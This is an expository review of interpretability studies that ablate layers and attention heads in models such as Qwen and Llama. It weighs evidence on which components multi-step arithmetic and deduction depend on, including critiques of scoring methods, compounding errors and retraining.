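The critical layers stayed largely the same after instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training establishes them and that post-training refines what is already there. The result is good evidence that post-training doesn't shift the dependence to other layers, but weaker evidence that those layers keep doing the same thing, since a layer can remain necessary while its contribution changes. For trivia questions, where no layer stood out in this way, the pattern across layers also persisted after post-training.

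Nepal and colleagues then removed attention and the feed-forward block separately in the instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both parts mattered, and their effects added up. In Llama's layer 18, removing attention made little difference, while removing the feed-forward block did about as much damage as removing the whole layer.

The result for layer 18 is the easiest to interpret, because its feed-forward block evidently works without the attention just before it. In layers 15 and 23, removing attention may do some of its damage by changing the feed-forward block's normal input, so the experiment can't show how much attention contributes directly.

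### Scoring can hide the need for a layer

Earlier work on shrinking models suggested that many middle and deep layers are dispensable. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, attributed part of this impression to how researchers score answers. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two of their scoring methods compared the probabilities the model gave to the available answers, and the third required the model to write text until it reached an answer.

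When the test compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered accuracy substantially. The questions were the same, so the difference came from how the model had to answer. Multiple-choice scoring only requires the model to rank the right option above three others once, while writing an answer requires it to rank a suitable token above the rest of the vocabulary at every step. A disturbance too small to reverse the multiple-choice ranking can easily change one of these token rankings.

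Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B greatly lowered its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark that normally requires written answers. The score fell by more than 50 points in the worst cases, and the falls were similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Layer 35 is the model's last, so removing it may damage the output step more than the reasoning before it. The importance of layer 23 in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B is a coincidence, because the models have 36 and 28 layers, which puts layer 23 at relative depths of 0.66 and 0.85.

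Song and colleagues draw inconsistent conclusions about which layers reasoning depends on. In their abstract, they conclude that it relies heavily on the deeper layers. But when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, removing shallow and middle layers reduced both models' scores the most, by 60 points or more. Distillation raised the baseline score and made the deeper layers slightly less critical. From this comparison, they conclude that written reasoning depends mainly on representations formed in the shallow-to-middle layers, and that deeper layers stabilise it.

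The disagreement probably comes more from differences between the models than from differences in reasoning. The abstract fits Nepal and colleagues' results for Qwen. The distillation experiment used Llama, where they had also found the critical layers near the middle.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, found that mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, depended most on the late layers. They skipped each of its 28 language layers as it solved GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, which contain no images. Errors increased most when they skipped layers in the last third of the network, from 19 to 27. They also tested visual tasks by replacing the image information at one layer with that of another picture. Simple recognition depended mostly on the early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects depended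 on the early and middle ones.

This agrees with the result for Qwen-2.5-7B, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because the two models belong to the same family and have the same number of layers. Li and colleagues also limited each answer to 128 tokens, which is too few for many competition problems, so skipping a layer could raise the error rate merely by making the model wordier. The two curves in the image comparison measure different kinds of importance, because swapping image information shows when the model uses the picture, whereas skipping a layer shows whether the model can do without that layer.

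### The contrast with factual recall

The claim that certain layers are special to mathematics rests largely on a comparison with trivia. Nepal and colleagues repeated their layer removals on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, and accuracy fell by at most 10 to 30 percent. That range presumably excludes the earliest layers, without which the models couldn't write coherently. No layer between the earliest and the last caused a collapse like the one at Qwen's layer 23.

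The trivia test was scored more leniently than the mathematics test. A trivia answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, so a damaged model could ramble, name several candidates and still be marked correct. In mathematics, only the final answer counted. Nepal and colleagues asked the Qwen base model to answer the trivia questions directly, but told the Llama base model to think step by step. Some trivia responses may therefore have been long, but they could contain the right name even if their reasoning was incoherent.

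Song and colleagues compared tasks with more uniform scoring. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, and on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematical problems. The model did not write out solutions for either. On HellaSwag, removing early layers lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and removing later ones made almost no difference. On MathQA, accuracy fell by at most 6 points, but removing middle layers also lowered it. This supports the idea that the middle layers have a special role in mathematics, though the effect is small.

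Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, claim more broadly that early and middle layers mainly support recall and deeper ones enable reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, disabling components that were more active during recall lowered accuracy by 15 percent on recall questions and 2 percent on reasoning questions. Disabling the components associated with reasoning lowered accuracy by 3 percent on recall questions and 14 percent on reasoning questions. Disabling randomly chosen sets of components of the same size lowered accuracy by about 2 percent on each type of question.

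Selective damage in both directions is the right kind of evidence, but the test had only 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, so a fall of 15 points would mean four or five more wrong answers. Many of the reasoning questions were puzzles about unfamiliar languages, and none of those described involved calculation. The layers don't fit the claim well either. Only layers 1, 2 and 18 were consistently specialised for reasoning, while the layers specialised for recall included 17, 19 and 25. The abstract also mentions a consistent pattern across Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but the experiments as described used only one Qwen model, and Fartale and colleagues list Llama and Mistral as future work.

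### What goes wrong in the solutions

Nepal and colleagues print two failed solutions by damaged models. The problem is to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes.

Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly finds that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute and rightly decides to divide 120 by 0.4, but gets 2400 instead of 300. It is also right to divide by 60 next, to convert minutes to hours, but it calculates 2400/60 as 30 instead of 40. Without layer 15, the Llama base model also chooses the right steps, but it calculates 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. It then multiplies 120 by 4 correctly, but calculates 480/60 as 96 instead of 8.

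Both models still produce fluent solutions with correct plans, and each gets at least one calculation right. All four mistakes are in divisions, but two solutions are far too few to show that division is especially vulnerable. The Qwen model's answer of 2400 may also come from using the wrong number rather than from failing to divide, since 2400 is 120 times 20 and the problem mentions 20 minutes.

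Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with that of Nepal and colleagues, looked for such failures more systematically in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They removed single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested the models on GSM8K, writing short programs and summarising news articles.

Removing certain layers sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K and on the programming test HumanEval+. Summary quality fell much less, except where the removal disrupted writing in general. In one faulty solution, a pruned model correctly sets up the multiplication of 32 chickens by 6 eggs but gets 364 instead of 192. It then multiplies 364 by 7 and gets 2448 instead of 2548.

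To find out whether broken text explained the falls in accuracy, Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the models repeated sequences of four tokens and how similar their responses were. Both measures were high at some of the layers where accuracy fell, such as layer 2 in Qwen. Near the sharp falls on mathematics and code in Qwen and Llama, however, the text remained largely normal, so wrong answers did not require repetition. Removing layer 24 from Mistral greatly increased repetition without lowering accuracy, because the model gave a valid answer before it began repeating itself.

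Without layer 23, Qwen wrote many more programs with unbalanced parentheses. Closing a parenthesis requires no arithmetic, but like arithmetic it has one right answer that depends on earlier tokens. Layer 23 may therefore support several kinds of exact operation, not just mathematics. News summaries are a poor test of whether a model can still be exact, because a summary can omit a detail and still be good.

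### Choosing a calculation and carrying it out

The damaged solutions suggest that the critical layers matter more for calculating than for planning. Cheng and colleagues had separated these two skills using a different method, and their results agree surprisingly well with those from removing layers.

Cheng and colleagues worked with problems that a model answers immediately. Suppose one problem requires 5 + 3 and another requires 11 − 7. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the first problem into the second, one layer at a time, and checked which answer became more likely. Copying at layers 13 and 14 of Llama-3-8B made 18 more likely. Since 18 is 11 + 7, the model had received the operation from the first problem but still used the numbers of the second. From layer 15 on, copying increasingly produced 8, the answer to the first problem, and by layer 18 it did so with near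 certainty.

The operation also transferred from problems with letters instead of numbers. Copying from a problem about x − y into one about 5 + 3 made 2 more likely than 8. The model must therefore represent subtraction independently of the particular numbers and the wording of the story.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Llama-3-8B selects the operation at layers 13 and 14, brings in the numbers at layers 15 and 16, and calculates from layer 18, mainly in the feed-forward blocks. They also conclude that Qwen-2.5-7B selects the operation at layers 18 to 20 and begins calculating at layer 22 or 23.

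Nepal and colleagues found layers 15 and 18 critical in Llama and layer 23 critical in Qwen. Llama brings in the numbers at layer 15 and calculates at layer 18, while Qwen has just begun calculating at layer 23. The components match too, since the feed-forward block was the part of Llama's layer 18 that mattered. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that, on bare sums, an attention head in layer 15 of Llama3-8B fetched the second number. Three experiments, on bare sums, one-line stories and full solutions, therefore point to the same few layers.

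Removing a layer that selects the operation doesn't have a noticeably larger effect than removing other layers. This may be because several layers share this function, so the others can compensate when one is removed. Another possible reason is that a model that has already written "120/0.4 =" can get the operation from the text.

Written steps seem to help with calculation far more than with planning. Cheng and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points when the models had to evaluate a given expression. When they had to produce the expression from the story without evaluating it, the gain was 17.6 points for expressions with numbers and 6.7 points for expressions with letters.

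These models still make planning errors, though. Llama-3-8B produced the right expression with letters for 45.7 percent of the GSM8K problems without written steps, and for 56.7 percent with them. Removing a layer could make planning worse, and a wrong plan with correct arithmetic is harder to notice than a mistake such as 120/0.4 = 2400. Nobody has sorted a large sample of solutions from models with layers removed into planning errors and calculation errors, which would be the natural next step.

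### How small errors grow over a long solution

The objection that long answers exaggerate a layer's role applies to wrong steps as well as to broken text. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 98 percent of the time, and removing a layer lowers this to 85 percent. If one mistake spoils the answer and the steps fail independently, accuracy on a problem with n steps is

accuracy = pⁿ

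where p is the accuracy of one step. For eight steps, the intact model gets 0.98⁸ = 85 percent of the problems right and the damaged model gets 0.85⁸ = 27 percent.

A 13 percent loss on a single step becomes a 68 percent loss on the whole problem. If answering a trivia question is like taking one step, the same layer would account for a 13 percent loss on trivia and a 68 percent loss on mathematics. Both figures fall within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues report, so the contrast they found could arise even if the layer were equally important for recalling a fact and for taking a step in a calculation.

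GSM8K problems require at most eight steps, and many require fewer. On a four-step problem, a 70 percent loss overall requires a loss of about 26 percent on each step, because 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.30. That per-step loss is substantial but still within the range for trivia.

Compounding can't easily explain which layers stand out. If removing one layer lowers the accuracy of each step to 96 percent and removing another lowers it to 85 percent, accuracy over eight steps falls to 72 and 27 percent. The gap grows from 11 points to 45, but the order stays the same. Layer 23 of Qwen would therefore still be more important than its neighbours for a single step. The objection does undermine the impression that the other layers hardly matter.

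Those other layers matter much more on longer problems. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems on which models often write thousands of tokens, and found that almost every layer mattered. They conclude that reasoning depends on layers throughout the network rather than on a small set of them.

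The two findings come from models in the same family, so the large difference in problem length may explain why they disagree. If removing an ordinary layer spoiled only 0.5 percent of steps, the model would still solve 96 percent of eight-step problems but only 37 percent of 200-step problems. The layer would look dispensable on GSM8K and essential on AIME24. Whether a layer counts as critical therefore depends partly on the test, whose problems must be long enough to reveal serious damage but short enough that slight damage rarely changes the answer.

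Wang and colleagues observed the same dependence on length when they removed the layers of Qwen3-8B that seemed least influential. The model's MMLU score declined gradually, but its AIME24 score collapsed after one layer was removed and was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

Some failures on AIME24, however, involved looping rather than an accumulation of small mistakes. Wang and colleagues classed a response as looping if a sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. Removing one layer from s1.1-7B by the same method increased the proportion of looping responses from 30 to 83 percent. In pruned versions of Qwen3-8B, a strong penalty on repeated tokens during generation cut accuracy from 48 to 12 percent, perhaps because a mathematical solution has to repeat numbers and symbols.

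### What a one-token test can settle

Shrestha and colleagues designed a test that avoids the problem of long solutions, in which an early mistake can carry through to the answer. They gave the models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and examined only the first token of the answer, restricted to the digits 0 to 9.

Removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, and much the same layers mattered as on GSM8K. This is direct evidence that the middle layers are necessary for the arithmetic itself. Compounding may exaggerate how important they are for full solutions, but it can't be the only reason they matter.

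The test has no matching question about facts, so it doesn't show that arithmetic depends on these layers more than recall does. Song and colleagues' probability scores provide part of this comparison. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B also had to choose among a few options without writing anything, and only the first few layers were critical. Together, the two experiments suggest that Llama's middle layers are especially important for arithmetic, for reasons unrelated to the length of the answer. A single study with both kinds of question, matched for the intact model's accuracy, would provide stronger evidence.

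It is less clear how much of the loss on GSM8K the test explains. Each test question requires the model to perform two operations in one pass, and the intact Llama model answers only about 60 percent correctly. In a written solution, the model would usually perform one operation at a time and write down the first result, so a layer could be essential for chaining two operations internally but much less important for a single written step. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the test can identify a region of the network more reliably than it ranks neighbouring layers.

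### How much retraining restores

Shrestha and colleagues removed a group of layers from a model, usually a quarter of the network, and tested whether a short period of training could repair it. Such training should work if the other layers can easily take over. They trained the pruned model on answers that the intact model had written, which worked better than training on answers from existing datasets.

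In their most favourable test, they fine-tuned all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K's training problems. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's test problems.

| Model | Pruned | Pruned, best after training | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not given | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Llama and Qwen regained roughly two thirds to three quarters of their original accuracy, and Mistral only a quarter. Performance on multiple-choice tests was much easier to recover, and in one experiment with general training data, a pruned Llama model retained 91 percent of it. The one-token arithmetic test also remained difficult. Llama reached about 50 percent on it after training, compared with 60 percent before pruning.

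Much more training may not be enough either. Minitron, a public model with half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained on about 94 billion more tokens after pruning. It got 13 percent of the one-token questions right, barely better than choosing a digit at random, and further fine-tuning did not restore the ability. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because Minitron differs from their own models in several ways. They also note that its developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code.

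Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result with 10,000 worked solutions. Training almost eliminated the verbatim loops, but accuracy stayed below that of the intact model, and the gap widened as the models were given more tokens for reasoning. One retrained model stopped repeating itself but chose the wrong prime number and answered 5 instead of 110.

These experiments test the loss of depth in general more than the loss of layer 15, 18 or 23, since the researchers removed many layers at once and didn't select the critical ones. Llama's rise from 0.9 to 51.5 percent shows that the remaining layers can learn to do much of what the removed layers did, so the ability isn't tied absolutely to its original layers. But the removed layers were not simply redundant, because the remaining ones don't fully learn their work from a few thousand solutions.

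### Critical layers by relative depth

The table compares the layers that stood out in full solutions with the layers where, according to Cheng and colleagues, calculation begins in immediate answers. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Study and test | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues, full solutions | Qwen-2.5-7B | 23 | 0.85 |
| Nepal and colleagues, full solutions | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 and 18 | 0.48 and 0.58 |
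| Song and colleagues, full solutions | Qwen3-8B | 6, 23 and 35 | 0.17, 0.66 and 1.00 |
| Li and colleagues, short solutions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19 to 27 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Cheng and colleagues, immediate answers | Llama-3-8B | 18 | 0.58 |
| Cheng and colleagues, immediate answers | Qwen-2.5-7B | 22 to 23 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Cheng and colleagues, immediate answers | Qwen-2.5-14B | 36 | 0.77 |

The important layers are at different depths in different models, though models in the same family agree most closely. Calculation begins about four fifths of the way through both Qwen-2.5 models, but a little past the middle in Llama. The claim that reasoning happens in the late layers is therefore roughly true of Qwen-2.5 but false of Llama. Qwen3-8B fits neither pattern, because its critical layers are near the beginning, in the middle and at the very end.

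In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that models use deeper layers for harder problems. Such a pattern might be expected, because a model that combines several results in one pass needs each result before it can take the next step. But the average depth of the layers that most affected later computation did not increase with the difficulty of problems from the MATH dataset. When the researchers erased the vectors of individual tokens in an arithmetic question, they found that tokens for later steps did not stay important into deeper layers than tokens for earlier steps did.

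They also skipped layers of Llama-3.1-70B on ten GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the model's prediction of the next token but hardly changed its internal computation at later tokens. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results that the model will reuse.

That conclusion needs a qualification for written solutions. Csordás and colleagues kept the text fixed, so skipping a layer could affect later tokens only through the model's internal vectors. When a model writes its own solution, a late layer can also affect later steps through the tokens it helps choose.

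## Attention heads that multi-step solutions depend on

As a model writes each token of a solution, its attention heads can bring in information from the problem and the solution so far. A layer contains a dozen heads or more, so removing whole layers can't show whether a solution depends on all of them or only a few. Several studies have therefore removed heads individually or in small groups, and most report that a few heads are essential.

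### What a head could contribute

In the problem about Beth's cookies, the model writes 4 × 2 = 8 and then has to multiply 8 by 12. The 8 is already in the text, so a head only has to fetch it, as it would fetch a number from the question. The hard part is picking the 8 rather than the 4, the 2 or the 16. Fetching a number from the question and carrying an earlier result forward may therefore be the same operation, applied to different parts of the text.

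Attention heads could also help the model repeat a type of step. Induction heads find an earlier passage like the current one and copy what came next, so they could help the model lay out its second multiplication like its first.

The model must also keep working until it has the answer and then stop. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) include a solution in which a fine-tuned model finds the correct answer, 540, starts to check its work, and then gives 286 as its final answer.

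To write any long text, a model must copy, repeat patterns and stop at the right point, so removing a head can ruin a solution even if that head does nothing mathematical. The usual controls therefore matter here too: removing random heads for comparison, reading the text the model writes after the removal, and testing it on other tasks.

### Two heads that fetch numbers

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models for the heads whose removal most lowers accuracy on GSM8K. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it would take 5,120 evaluations to test every head, remove the one whose loss lowers accuracy most, and repeat until five are gone. Their method needed only 100, because they zeroed a different random group of many heads in each evaluation and then worked out which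 heads accounted for the drops in accuracy.

They assume that the effects of removing heads roughly add up:

yᵢ = β + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ + noise

Here yᵢ is the accuracy in run i, β is the accuracy of the intact model, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if run i removes head j and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the effect of removing head j. With 100 runs and 1,024 unknown effects, many solutions fit equally well. They choose the one that minimises

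(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

where M is the number of runs and λ sets a penalty on the total size of the effects. The penalty favours explanations that involve few heads.

Suppose a model with four heads, A, B, C and D, scores 80 percent when intact. It scores 50 percent without A and B, 50 percent without A and C, and 80 percent without B and D. It might be that only A matters, and removing it lowers the score by 30 points. Or it might be that removing either B or C lowers the score by 30 points and removing D raises it by 30. Both explanations fit all three runs, but the method picks the first because its effects total 30 points, ignoring sign, while those in the second total 90.

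Zeroing the five heads whose removal was estimated to do the most harm lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B by 40.6 points and that of Qwen-2.5-7B by 60.5 points. The smallest loss was 22.8 points, in Llama-3.2-1B. The average score on four general tests, including MMLU, fell by at most 1.3 points in any model. Bair and colleagues' GSM8K results don't support their conclusion that larger models depend more heavily on a few heads. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 23.3 points, less than the 7-billion and 3-billion versions.

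In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15 caused most of the damage, lowering accuracy by 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues report that these heads fetch the first and second numbers of a bare sum in Llama3-8B. Bair and colleagues identified them differently, using only accuracy on word problems. The simplest explanation is that the model uses the same two heads at every step of a written solution, because each calculation needs its numbers at the equals sign.

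Disabling the five heads chosen on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a set of bare arithmetic questions by 60.2 points, and disabling five heads chosen on those questions lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37.2 points. Neither the arithmetic questions nor the general tests, where scores hardly changed, need long solutions. Small errors that build up over many steps therefore can't be the only cause of the loss. That objection does apply to much of the evidence about whole layers.

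The evidence that these heads serve only mathematics is weaker. Bair and colleagues left out heads that affected many tasks, so the remaining heads were bound to look more specialised. The general tests also seldom require the model to retrieve numbers from a text, so they could miss a head that does this for dates and prices as well as sums.

Their main results don't include a comparison with five random heads, but they compared their choices with an exhaustive ranking made by removing each head separately. With 100 runs, the quick search found on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five. The evidence is therefore strong for the two number-fetching heads and much weaker for the identity of the other three. Although the solution needs the task-specific heads, they can't produce it on their own. In preliminary tests, a model performed poorly when most of its other heads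 were removed.

### Heads that break everything

Removing an attention head can sharply lower mathematical accuracy even if the head is not specific to mathematics, as the heads that Bair and colleagues set aside show. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head 29 of layer 1 lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 81.3 points, about twice the drop on GSM8K from removing the five mathematical heads. It also lowered programming scores by 63.4 points and general test scores by 37.9. Without this head, the model often repeated one sentence of its solution over and over on GSM8K, and on one programming test it answered every question with a function that checks whether a number is prime.

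Bair and colleagues call these "universal heads". They found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, typically in the first two layers. One of these heads attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suggest it may support attention sinks, a pattern in which heads with no useful information to retrieve attend to the first token.

Heads in the last layer can be just as hard to interpret. Song and colleagues found that removing certain single heads from layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, lowered accuracy by about 60 points, roughly as much as removing one of the model's critical layers. But no attention follows this layer, so a head's output there cannot reach another position inside the network. It can influence a later step only by helping to choose the next token.

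If removing an attention head in layer 35 lowers accuracy, the head might copy the right digit into the answer, or it might support ordinary writing. The model also has only one feed-forward block left to compensate for the loss, so the head may look more important than an equally useful head in layer 20. The size of the fall in accuracy doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Choosing the next step in a deduction

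Number-fetching heads explain how a model could carry out a step, but the model must also choose which step comes next. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the heads responsible for this choice in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, using logic problems without arithmetic. A simple problem might state that A and C are true, that A implies B, and that B and C together imply D, and then ask whether D is true. The prompt includes solved examples in a fixed symbolic format, and the model writes its deductions one by one.

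Most of the models' uncertainty, defined as giving the correct token a probability below 0.8, fell at three kinds of choice: which known fact to use, whether to add another fact or stop, and which rule to apply. The models predicted nearly everything else with confidence. These three choices are the closest match in any of the studies to deciding how a solution should continue.

For each choice, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts, one clean and one altered, that differed in a fact or a rule and therefore led to different tokens. They copied one head's output at a time from the clean prompt into the altered one and measured how much more likely the clean prompt's token became. They did this both at the changed fact or rule and at the token just before the choice. An effect at the first position suggests that the head picks up the changed information, and an effect at the second suggests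 that it takes part in the choice.

Heads that pick up facts and rules were in earlier layers than heads that influence which rule is chosen. The choice of rule depended on very few heads. In Llama, copying a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average, and in the Qwen models the largest effect was more than 12 points. Path patching showed that information passed between the two groups. For example, information about a rule's conditions passed from heads in layers 11 and 12 of Llama to one in layer 19. Several heads served more than one of these functions.

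Nguyen and colleagues compared removing chosen heads with removing random ones, a control that Bair and colleagues' main results lack. They zeroed the top five heads (eight in Phi-4) for each of six functions, about 3 percent of all heads, and separately removed a random 3 percent, averaging the results over three draws. Removing the chosen heads brought the proportion of correct deduction steps close to zero in all four models. Removing a third of the chosen heads still did more damage than removing a random 3 percent.

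The damaged models kept to the required format but filled it with wrong deductions. This failure is only partly visible in their final answers, but it is clear from Nguyen and colleagues' separate count of correct steps. Phi-4 still got 44.6 percent of final answers right on ProntoQA, where every answer is true or false, and 29.2 percent on ProofWriter, which has three possible answers. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to guessing.

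These heads also contribute to tasks other than deduction. Removing only the heads for one kind of choice lowered MMLU scores about as much as removing random heads, but removing all of them lowered the scores considerably more. There is no direct evidence that the model uses the same heads to choose the steps of a word problem. The Llama heads that Nguyen and colleagues discuss individually don't include the two number-fetching heads, which would fit the idea that some heads help choose a step and others supply its numbers. A researcher could test this idea by removing each group separately while the model solves GSM8K problems and sorting the mistakes into wrong plans and wrong calculations.

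### Removing heads from a chain of thought

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, asked which heads make a chain of thought useful. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and simple word problems from the SVAMP dataset. Each problem they used needed only one or two operations, so the problems barely count as multi-step.

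Dura and colleagues had the model solve each problem once with written steps and once without, giving its answer after the words "The answer is" both times. They copied a head's output at one token of the written steps into the run without steps, at the position where the answer was due. They repeated this for every head and every token of the steps, and measured how close the predicted probabilities came to those from the run with steps.

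Copying any single head made little difference, so the researchers grouped the tokens by part of speech, took the three most effective heads for each group, and copied them all together, about 12 heads per problem. The average distance between the two sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 0.69, fell from 0.39 to 0.24. Copying random numbers into heads selected in a similar way gave a distance of 0.40.

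Dura and colleagues then zeroed the selected heads while the model wrote its solutions. Accuracy fell from 65.63 percent to 0, and to 37.5 percent when they zeroed the same number of random heads instead. The test used only 32 problems, so these figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, and the table gives the number of correct answers. "Sensitive heads" are those that moved the prediction most towards the written-steps result when they were given random activations.

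| Heads removed | Written steps | Immediate answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen with chain-of-thought activations | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Sensitive heads | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Random heads | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Even with only 32 problems, the difference between 0 and 12 correct answers is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 4 could be. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing heads that the output is sensitive to, whatever information they normally carry. On immediate answers, removing these sensitive heads did slightly more harm than removing those chosen with real activations.

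Dura and colleagues chose a new set of heads for each problem and tested it on that same problem, which also favours a large effect. They chose the heads by their influence at the final answer but removed them at every token, so the test doesn't separate heads that help reach the answer from heads that help state it.

The damaged solutions suggest a wider breakdown. In one problem, the model must find how many 4-square-foot tiles cover a 2-by-12-foot room. It correctly calculates an area of 24, then repeats the multiplication endlessly instead of dividing by 4. In another, it mixes a question about planks and nails with the worked example, in which John shares 24 cookies among 6 friends, and writes that John has 24 planks to divide equally among 6 friends. When the prompt contains no words, it answers 28 − 15 with 28. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as supporting several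 overlapping functions, including keeping the example separate from the question and producing numbers. This interpretation is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than the fall to zero suggests.

### Heads that appear during post-training

Park and colleagues argue that post-training gives a model new reasoning heads. Post-training doesn't add heads to the network, so "new" means newly included in a circuit.

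The circuits were found with attribution patching of connections, using integrated gradients. Each pair of prompts shared a competition problem but had different openings to the solution. A base model might begin "To determine", while a reasoning model begins "Okay, so I have this problem". For each model, its own kind of opening was the clean prompt and the other kind was the corrupted one. The 5,000 highest-scoring connections were kept, and weak ones were then removed. A head counts as emergent if it is in the post-trained model's circuit but not the base model's.

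Comparing versions of a problem that differ in style but have the same numbers and question is a doubtful way to find mathematical heads, because it would also pick out heads that merely help the model continue in a chatty tone. Comparing two problems with the same opening but different quantities would have been a better test.

The base circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B contained 56 heads. The circuit of a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 32 heads that the base circuit lacked. Park and colleagues also trained the base model themselves with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate written solutions, and 34 heads emerged. About half of these had appeared by the first checkpoint, after 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training.

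For reinforcement learning they used group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes 16 solutions to a problem, and each solution receives an advantage of

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each wrong one, the correct solutions get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Only 19 heads emerged with this kind of training. Heads entered and left the circuit as training went on, and the number in the circuit rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search that tries out heads and discards those that don't help.

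That interpretation goes beyond the evidence, because a correlation with the reward doesn't show that training selected any particular head. The learning rate was also 40 times higher in supervised tuning than in the main GRPO run, and larger changes to the weights would be expected to bring more heads into the circuit. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO used an even lower rate in Llama-3.2-1B and still came to activate many heads, much as supervised tuning did. The contrast between the two methods is therefore less clear in this second model family.

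### What the collapse shows

When Park and colleagues zeroed a few of the heads that emerged during supervised tuning, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 56.0 percent to 0.1 percent, and accuracy on two sets of competition problems fell to zero or nearly zero. The paper gives the number of heads as about five in one place and about ten in another.

On both competition sets, the scores before removal are identical to those the paper reports for the base model, so Park and colleagues seem to have removed the heads from that model. If so, the model depended on these heads before supervised tuning, and they can't be the source of an ability that tuning added. The result would instead show that the circuit method missed heads the base model needed.

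Park and colleagues didn't compare these results with removing random heads, and they don't describe what the damaged model wrote. A universal head among those removed could have caused the whole collapse. They say the heads come from the middle and late layers, but the five examples they list for supervised tuning are all from layers 0 to 11 of 28, and one is in layer 0.

Their experiments with distilled models include a more informative control, in which they removed five to ten heads from one of three groups: heads that emerged during distillation, heads found only in the base model's circuit, and heads from circuits for trivia questions. The table shows percent accuracy on the 30 AIME 2024 problems and the somewhat easier AMC problems.

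| Distilled model and test | Intact | Without emergent heads | Without base-model heads | Without trivia heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, AMC | 81.9 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, the trivia heads were far more important for mathematics than the emergent heads, which are supposedly the reasoning heads. The trivia heads probably include some that the model needs to write anything at all. Removing the emergent heads lowered the AIME score by 3.4 points, or one problem out of 30. In the larger model, the AIME score rose whichever group was removed. These results give little support to the idea that the emergent heads are especially important for reasoning.

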